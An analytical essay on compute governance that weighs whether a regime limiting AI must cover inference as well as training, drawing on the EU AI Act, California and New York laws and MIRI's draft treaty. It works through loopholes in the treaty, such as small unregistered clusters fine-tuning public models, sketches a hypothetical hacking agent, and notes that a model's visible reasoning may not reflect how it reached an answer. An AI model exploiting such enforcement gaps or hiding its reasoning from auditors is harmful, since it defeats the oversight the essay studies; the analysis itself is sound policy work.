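# Training compute or inference compute: what a regime to limit AI must cover

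## Training compute, inference compute and what it means to cover them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer or limit artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. More ambitious proposals would cap training by treaty, or stop it above a certain scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reasons for governing AI through chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that an authority can count and withhold. Large AI projects also need thousands of chips and a lot of power, which makes them hard to hide, and a handful of firms dominate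 key steps in making the chips.

Most of these proposals count the compute used to train a model. A trained model runs on far less hardware, often in scattered places, and people who want to limit AI disagree about whether a regime has to cover that hardware too.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions or more adjustable coefficients called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the network a huge amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), have it predict each next token, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then refines the model, and the part of it that matters most here is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, a checker scores them, and the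 training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. That share has since fallen. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites this report as a sign of how the use of compute is changing.

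Inference means running the finished model. The model takes in a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token requires another pass through the network, and the weights don't change.

An AI agent works by repeated inference. A program calls the model, carries out the action that the output specifies, such as running code or opening a web page, then feeds the result back in and calls the model again. This can continue for minutes or hours. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code works this way. However long the agent runs, it adds nothing to the model's training compute.

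Inference also happens inside training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which are then scored, and developers also run existing models to write synthetic text for training new ones. Ord therefore separates inference at deployment, which serves users, from inference during training, which produces material for a better model, though the two look much alike on a chip.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

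A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training thresholds are set in FLOP, the total number of operations, while chip specifications give speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second.

Analysts commonly measure computing speed against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak of 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. They express other hardware as a number of H100-equivalents, but their methods differ. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips on their peak 8-bit speed, or on 16-bit speed if they lack an 8-bit mode. By this measure, one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equals about 2.3 H100s.

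Sixteen H100s make a useful worked example, because the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would cover linked chips above that size. Together they peak at 16 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Dividing 10^22 FLOP by that speed gives roughly 632,000 seconds, a little over a week. A total of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would keep the same sixteen chips busy for a thousand years. (Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so newer runs whose size nobody has published have probably passed Grok 4.)

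In practice, chips run below their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training uses 15–35% of a chip's peak, and that reinforcement learning uses less because so much of it is inference. At their pre-training rates, the sixteen chips need three to seven weeks for 10^22 FLOP and about six to thirteen years for 10^24.

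The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic, but the speed of inference also depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can read it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A regime that counted H100-equivalents over that year would have missed a good part of the growth in capacity to run agents.

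### The activity a rule restricts and the hardware it must cover

Arguments about "covering inference" often confuse the activity a rule restricts with the rule's coverage. The restricted activity might be training or running a model above some size. Coverage is the hardware that the authorities must know about and be able to check for the rule to hold. A rule that restricts a narrow activity can still need wide coverage.

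Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP but doesn't limit inference. A firm that uses 2,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions complies with it. Yet those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six days at full speed, or in 17 to 39 days at Denain and Wu's rates. Inspectors can't know whether the ban holds if they don't know the building exists or can't tell what its machines are doing. So to enforce a rule on training alone, they would have to monitor this site even though it has only run inference, unless something about the hardware, such as slow links between the chips, makes it useless for training.

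Inference during training widens the problem because some of the work of making a model can be done elsewhere and look like ordinary inference. In an extreme case, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Distillation shifts work in a similar way. A small "student" model learns to match the outputs of a large "teacher", and rules commonly count only the student's run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the original training budget. The teacher can also belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, so Anthropic's inference became MiniMax's training data. Whether such work counts depends on how the rule is written. The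 EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the training total, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, did not.

Conversely, authorities can monitor hardware without restricting its use. Sastry and colleagues discuss two such measures, an international registry of AI chips and reporting duties for cloud providers. They also recommend leaving out small-scale compute, and by "AI chips" they mean high-end data-centre chips, so their scheme doesn't cover gaming graphics cards. These exclusions are sensible for a rule about giant training runs but harder to justify for a rule on running models, because a machine far too small to train a model may be big enough to run it.

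### How AI companies divide their compute

The most recent detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October ahead of a share sale. The table follows the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
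|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn (66%) |

In the first half of 2026, at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than serving users. Not all of that should be labelled "training", because the bottom row includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, which is inference, and the inference that takes place inside training. The split also reflects a shortage of compute. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its supply. Spending is rising fast, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's compute bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10bn, more than in the whole first half.

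The training run that produces the released model takes a small share of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, about $500m out of $5bn. For two much smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the year to mid or late 2025, they estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, failed ideas and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Anthropic hasn't published its proportions, but if they resembled any of these three, final runs would account for roughly 6 to 15% of its compute bill.

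A threshold on a single model's training compute measures only that share. The rest goes to experiments, data generation and serving customers, which don't run in separate, labelled buildings. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", like that of the 2,000-chip firm in the example above but on a much larger scale.

Company accounts also leave out most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A regime that monitored only these five would miss more than half of the hardware.

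### Why the question became pressing

When capability came mainly from bigger pre-training runs, limiting training was in practice almost the same as limiting AI. The most dangerous model would have been one of the largest, and training it would have required a vast cluster. Three developments have weakened this link between dangerous capability and large training runs.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI published a chart, which Ord reproduces, showing that the model's accuracy on hard mathematics rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer each question. Epoch AI compared o1 at its high-effort setting with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the score rose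 from 48% to 77%, although the added training had probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Because o1 had both extra training and longer answers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from inference alone. Either way, a rule that adds up training FLOP would barely have distinguished the two models.

Models then went from giving longer answers to working whole sessions as agents. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the coding-agent usage of OpenAI's own researchers, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. It estimates that the chip memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. Even the low end would be a very large workforce, and no training threshold would limit it.

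Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall one after it is published. A limit on training that began tomorrow would stop the next model but leave every published one in circulation. The best of these are not far behind the best closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber capability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

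These developments have mixed effects. Ord points out that if performance comes to depend on heavy inference, the weights alone are worth less, since whoever downloads or steals them still has to pay for the chips to run them. If a model needs a hundred times more inference per task, the same hardware can do only a hundredth as many tasks. This constrains people who want to run a model at scale. But someone who needs only a few tasks done very well, such as finding information on how to get a chemical or biological weapon (Ord's example), can use a lot of compute on each one, and more existing models become good enough.

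### Three positions and five questions

Some hold that covering training is enough, because new dangerous capabilities come from large training runs, which authorities can find and stop. Others hold that a regime must also cover inference, because existing models, run as agents in sufficient numbers, could do serious harm or advance AI research under a training ban. A third group thinks neither kind of compute is the right test, and would base the rules on what a model can do, which firm builds it or how someone uses it.

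The disagreement comes down to five questions, nearly all of them empirical.

1. How far can inference substitute for training? If enough compute at run time makes last year's model nearly as good as this year's, a cap on training caps less than its drafters suppose.
2. What does it take to run a capable agent, and what can an agent on modest hardware actually do? An agent that needs a rack of data-centre chips is a very different enforcement problem from one that fits on a gaming card.
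3. Who holds the hardware? Authorities can trace new data-centre accelerators much more easily than older ones that have changed hands, or consumer GPUs in private homes.
4. Can anyone keep inference hardware from being used for training? If so, the firm with 2,000 chips can be left alone under a training rule. If not, even people who care only about training have to watch it.
5. Does the hardware that a regime must cover grow with time? Better algorithms and faster chips shrink the equipment needed for any given capability, and a line drawn around today's large clusters may have to move down, year after year, towards machines that a great many people own.

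## The case that covering training is enough

People who would limit only training start from the fact that a model must be trained before anyone can run it. Training a frontier model is slow and expensive and happens in a few very large buildings, whereas copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. They conclude that a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of the world should act at the training cluster, before the model exists. The public would give up only future models and could keep using the ones it has.

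### Why training is easier to police than use

The amount of hardware needed for frontier training supports the view that covering training is enough. To finish a 10^26 FLOP run in ninety days, a developer needs about 13,000 H100s at full speed, or 37,000 to 87,000 at the rates Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. Sastry and colleagues cite a 20,000-chip Amazon supercomputer that draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. Data centres for such machines can cost several billion dollars and require permits and a large power allocation.

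Authorities can also deny people the hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre GPUs. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a cloud provider does when it cuts off a customer. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most FLOP any training run there could have used.

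Policing the use of models is much harder than policing their training. Sastry and colleagues note that one copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so authorities would struggle to find every machine running it, especially once someone has published or stolen the weights. They add that the harm from a model need not be proportional to how much people use it. Someone who gets a pathogen design from a model on a single machine can send the design anywhere. Controlling training is similar to how governments deal with chemical weapons, by controlling the precursors as well as the finished weapon.

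These are good reasons to regulate training, but they don't show that regulating training is enough. Sastry and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they expect rules on deployment to be part of any regime for frontier AI. A rule on inference may be hard to enforce, but that doesn't make inference safe. The case for leaving inference unregulated also has to assume that no model already in circulation could do catastrophic harm, however people run it.

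### How well training compute tracks danger

A rule based on training compute also assumes that compute is a decent guide to a model's abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most careful defence of this assumption. Across many experiments, more training compute has lowered a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. None of these three links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

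Supporters of training-compute limits prefer compute to better proxies because an authority can measure it early and without inspecting the model. A developer calculates a run's compute before starting, because a 10^26 FLOP run costs something like $70m in rented chips, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model.

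For these reasons Heim and Koessler want thresholds to work as a first filter. Crossing one should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of the model itself should then determine what its developer must do. They don't defend using a compute threshold as a ban.

They also recommend counting only pre-training, because the known relationships between compute and performance come from pre-training. Thousands of firms also adapt models made by others, and requiring each of them to measure and report compute again would be a great burden. They observed that fine-tuning used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

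That last observation is now out of date. On the reported split for Grok 4, released about a year later, counting only pre-training would have missed about half the total compute. Even when post-training used little compute, it mattered more than that amount suggests. Heim and Koessler estimate that the gains from such enhancements can equal those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They accept that thresholds will become less useful if pre-training matters less, though they expected the change to be gradual.

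### What the laws count as training compute

Three laws attach duties to a training-compute threshold as of December 2026, and none of them bans a model of any size.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or expecting to reach it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a provider can contest the presumption.

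The Act counts training compute broadly. Its recital 111 includes all computation intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning clearly fits that description. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) treat further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another firm that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The guidelines also count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled or compressed version is a general-purpose model, so a developer can't escape the rules by releasing only a small copy. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission enforces the Act on this basis,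 according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500m must also publish a safety framework.

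New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also applied to models distilled from a covered model, if the distillation cost more than $5m in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

All three laws follow Heim and Koessler's pattern of using compute to identify the models to which other duties apply. They rely on developers to report on themselves, which is reasonable when the developers are a handful of large companies with a lot to lose. But the people most likely to break a prohibition won't file a report, so enforcing one means finding out what hidden clusters are doing, which none of these laws requires anyone to do.

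### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a prohibition comes from the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run inspections. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

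The treaty has three limits on training:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, training is prohibited. This is a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP**, post-training is prohibited. This limit is mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so the treaty doesn't try to stop people using them. It tries to stop large improvements to them.
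- **Above 10^22 FLOP**, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the facility, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

Below 10^22 FLOP anyone may train without asking. The technical body can also exempt particular uses, such as medical tools or self-driving cars.

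The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU requires documentation and a hundredth of the amount at which California does. Scher and colleagues set it this low to leave a margin, because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model and because better algorithms get more out of each operation. They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

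The treaty's counting rules close one loophole. AI chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The rules count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit.

Two other loopholes seem to remain. First, the treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running a finished model to write synthetic data doesn't adjust its weights, so on a plain reading that compute doesn't count, although the EU would count it. Inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could object to it, but nobody would look at smaller runs. Second, the limits apply to each run separately. As drafted, the treaty doesn't add together several post-training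 runs on the same model, each just under 10^23 FLOP.

The synthetic data gap also worries people who otherwise defend the thresholds. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a MIRI fellowship, concludes that the thresholds remain a workable tool because models trained with more compute do better at any given amount of inference. But it treats the possibility that models will generate ever better training data for their successors as a more serious threat, and finds the evidence for it circumstantial "but harder to dismiss".

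#### Covered chip clusters

To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are, so the treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of memory on the chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a job together.

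Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the threshold by accident. The bandwidth threshold is higher than ordinary home internet speeds, so neighbours' gaming computers would not legally form a cluster. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to split an illegal training run among small groups of chips. Many chips reach the memory limit first. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, so ten of them make a covered cluster. Fifty-four graphics cards with 24 GB each would also be covered if they were in one room and the treaty's annex on chip types included them.

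Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to locate every covered cluster, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Owners would keep ownership of their chips. A very large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection, while a company with a few dozen chips would send them to a shared site and use them remotely. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. New chips would be tracked in the same way from the factory onwards.

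The argument from detectability is weaker for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect it to become "quite difficult". One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a power company would see about the same demand from sixteen of them as from a small street. At that size the search would rely on sales records, informants and police work. Sastry and colleagues' case was about machines with tens of thousands of chips, but a training run large enough to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP needs far fewer. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could complete one in under twelve days.

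#### Monitored inference and restricted research

Once the chips are in declared facilities, companies would be allowed to keep running existing models on them. Inspectors would check that the machines are doing inference, not training, using cameras, power measurements, declarations of each workload and repeat runs of some workloads. The technical body could also limit the speed of the links between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much more communication than inference. Where inspectors can't tell what a machine is doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

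Continued use of existing models is central to the politics of the proposal. It gives countries a reason to join, because only members may keep AI chips, and it spares governments from judging individual uses. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is building a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous, and they say limits on inference would need more invasive measures. The treaty restricts a narrow activity but has very wide coverage, because enforcing its rule about training requires monitoring nearly every inference cluster in the world.

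The treaty also restricts research. A cap on FLOP limits capability only while training methods stay the same, and better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations every year. Scher and colleagues therefore prohibit or control research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. They argue that if this research continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they don't think governments should monitor people's computers. They also want protection against sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

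They think the research ban is enforceable because so few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the people who really matter number in the hundreds. Each government would keep in touch with its own researchers, and American and Chinese officials could interview them.

The ban on algorithmic research is the main difference between this treaty and a simple training cap. This matters to people who favor the simple version, because the cap's own designers think a limit on training compute would not hold without a limit on algorithmic research.

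### Sixteen chips against the post-training limit

The choice of 16 H100s depends on how quickly an unmonitored cluster could break the rules. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of the chip's peak, which for an H100 equals its full 16-bit speed, and call these parameters "realistic but optimistic". Their times for sixteen chips therefore match the earlier worked example, at 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They conclude that someone with an unregistered cluster could exceed the reporting limit, but that breaking the outright ban would be impractical.

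They don't make the same calculation for the 10^23 limit on post-training, but it follows from their figures, since ten times 7.3 days is 73 days. The table adds the missing times and sets them all beside the dates by which they expect to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
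| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

Registration roughly keeps pace with the 10^24 limit. The coalition would expect to find each cluster at about the time it could first complete a banned training run, or shortly before. The schedule is roughly ten times too slow for the post-training limit. The owner of 100 hidden chips could finish a banned post-training run in 12 days and wouldn't expect an inspector until day 100. The last date in the column also conflicts with the treaty's deadline. Countries have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to the appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year.

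A cluster of exactly sixteen never has to register, because the definition covers only larger clusters. Its owner could break the post-training limit within three months, and five times in the first year.

Four things soften this result, though none removes it.

Real training is slower. At Denain and Wu's pre-training rates, sixteen H100s take seven to sixteen months to perform 10^23 FLOP, and reinforcement learning would take longer.

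Memory is also a constraint. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1,340 GB in 16-bit format. That is more than the whole cluster holds, and training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone. The owner would have to use a smaller model, compress the numbers or train a small set of added weights. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b would be easier to fit, at about 230 GB.

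The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP is also small by frontier standards. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into reinforcement learning, that stage used 2,500 times the limit. A small cluster can't repeat that work, whether or not it is inspected, but it can do ordinary fine-tuning. At 1% of pre-training compute, which Heim and Koessler give as typical, fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 22 days on sixteen H100s. That is well under the treaty's ban. The owner would be required to declare a run of that size, but with no inspectors there, nobody would notice an undeclared one.

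Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses and mention lowering the threshold to 8 H100s. But a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP would then take only 146 days instead of 73. Making it take a year at the same rate would require lowering the threshold to about three H100s, which cost under $100,000, and the coalition would have to search for single servers. Raising the post-training limit instead would let the owners of large clusters improve existing models further, with the inspectors' approval.

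The treaty can probably stop anyone from secretly training a new model of DeepSeek-V3's size on a small cluster, but it can't reliably stop someone with half a million dollars of hardware from improving a model that is already public. How much that matters depends mostly on how dangerous those public models already are.

### The condition: no dangerous model yet

Scher and colleagues accept that dependence. Responding to the suggestion that governments could pause AI later, they argue that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already exists, they write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". They say the same of AI that could automate much of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

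They judged in August 2025 that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That was a cautious judgement about the models of the time, and developers have released far stronger ones since. Whether the judgement still holds depends on what agents running on modest hardware can now do. The treaty provides for tests on models trained under its rules, but it has no built-in way of finding this out. The commentary notes that better prompting might make an old model much more capable, yet the treaty doesn't give the technical body an express power to restrict the use of an old model that turns out to be dangerous.

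The research ban indirectly restricts one kind of inference. A company that set agents to work on better training algorithms would be doing prohibited research, whether or not it trained anything. But the treaty relies on interviews, employment records and auditors placed in high-risk organisations to check the ban, and these all depend on the researchers being people, and only a few thousand of them. If capable agents can do the work, inspectors would need to see what is running on the chips, including those in the sixteen-chip clusters that the treaty leaves alone.

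A defender of training limits who gives up the condition can still argue for a training cap alongside other controls. The cap would block the next generation of models, which would presumably be more dangerous than the present one, and it would stop the list of things that inference controls have to cover from growing. But Scher and colleagues' reasoning doesn't support relying on a cap alone then. They warned that the technical situation "could deteriorate if action is deferred", and more than a year after they published the draft, no government has proposed adopting it.

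## The case that inference must be covered too

Scher and colleagues accept that limits on training are enough only if governments act before anyone has a dangerous model. People who want a regime to also cover inference think governments can't count on acting that early. Weights alone don't determine what a model can do, because the same weights achieve more with more computation per task. Someone who builds an agent on a published model trains nothing, so a rule about training doesn't apply to them.

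### The same weights with more computation

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind built in 2017, is a clear example of how much inference compute can add to a trained model's ability. Its neural network guided a search through possible continuations, which called the network thousands of times per move. Ord gives its rating on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, as 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when the same network picked the most promising move without it. The lower rating is about the level of a top human professional. At that gap, the version without search would win about five in a million games against the version with it.

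Language models gain less from extra inference, and less predictably. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which change the length of the answer but not the weights. Ruiloba Portilla plotted both models' scores at all three settings, and the scores usually rose with the number of tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses a mathematical model to derive a pattern already seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

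Ord worries that these gains can let a small model escape regulation. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference and so performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold. He expects the problem to appear first on a few important tasks, where someone might spend 100,000 times the usual inference and a regulator who looked at average use would not notice.

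He has become more cautious about how much this matters. In the first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that rapid growth in deployment inference would "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October 2025 he wrote only that it could "potentially undermine" them. With current methods, performance often reaches a plateau that more compute doesn't improve, and the most capable models are still likely to be those with the most training.

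Some advocates overstate the evidence. The Center for Data Innovation's *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* (2025) cites OpenAI's o1 chart as evidence that bigger models and longer training bring diminishing returns while extra inference brings sharper gains. According to Ord, the training half of that chart shows only reinforcement learning, so it can't support a claim about bigger models.

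### Three gaps in training-based rules

Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, of the French computing institute Inria, sets out the argument most systematically in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper identifies three gaps in rules that treat a model's capability as fixed once training ends. It criticizes both the EU's AI Act and developers' own responsible scaling policies, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities.

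A developer can train a model below the regulatory compute threshold and make up the difference with long reasoning at run time, which Caparelli Piochi calls threshold decoupling. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

R1 shows that the EU's threshold can miss a strong model, but it is weaker evidence that inference made up for less training compute, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning and efficient training methods. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of R1's match with o1 came from longer answers. A lower threshold would also cover R1, whose training run would be illegal under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

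Another gap is evaluation staleness. Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, at a fixed inference budget. If they or their customers later run it with a larger budget, the tests will have measured a weaker system than the one in use. The error could be big, since Caparelli Piochi reports that small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger run at standard settings. This seems to me the most practical of his points. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, already requires developers to account for inference compute. That helps only with models covered by the Act's rules on systemic risk.

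The remaining gap, reasoning opacity, limits what an auditor can learn from a model's intermediate text. Some companies hide that text, and experiments have found that even visible text doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. This problem would exist at any level of compute, and counting chips wouldn't solve it.

### Agents built on models that already exist

Caparelli Piochi argues that agents make all of this worse. One task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own long reasoning. Tests of single calls miss behaviour that appears only when the agent combines calls with tools and search results. The record of a task is scattered across many calls and tool outputs, and nobody keeps it systematically.

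He illustrates this with a hypothetical hacking agent. Its base model was trained below the regulatory threshold and scores below the danger line when tested alone at a standard budget. The agent's builder then lets it run code and search the web, and it lists the ways into a target system, tries attacks one after another and looks up newly disclosed software flaws. A training rule would not cover this change, because no one has trained a new model.

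He also says that the total inference of agents can far exceed the compute that trained their model. This holds for all the tasks together, but a single task uses far less compute than training did. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per weight, by the usual approximation, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also use. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so a token takes at most about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 calls and processes 100,000 tokens in each would use about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and matching R1's training run would take nearly 90,000 such tasks.

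Ellis-Mohr and colleagues calculate that producing 137 million answers with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, would emit as much carbon as training the model did. A service that handles a billion queries a day passes that number in a few hours.

Inference is awkward to regulate by total FLOP. A single dangerous task uses far too little compute to reach any threshold like those governments use for training, and a threshold on a service's total compute would mostly single out popular services. Proposals to cover inference therefore measure something else.

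### Declared budgets, tests and logs

Caparelli Piochi proposes modest reforms. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, support that figure with signed technical specifications and logs, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. For high-risk applications, they would also keep complete reasoning records and show them to auditors on request. He thinks regulators could add these measures to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes, and national AI safety institutes could adopt them, without waiting for a research breakthrough.

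Testing at the maximum budget seems worth doing whatever else a regime covers. But given his own account of agents, the declaration is flawed because it applies to each call. An agent that makes 300 calls at the declared maximum uses 300 times the budget the regulator saw.

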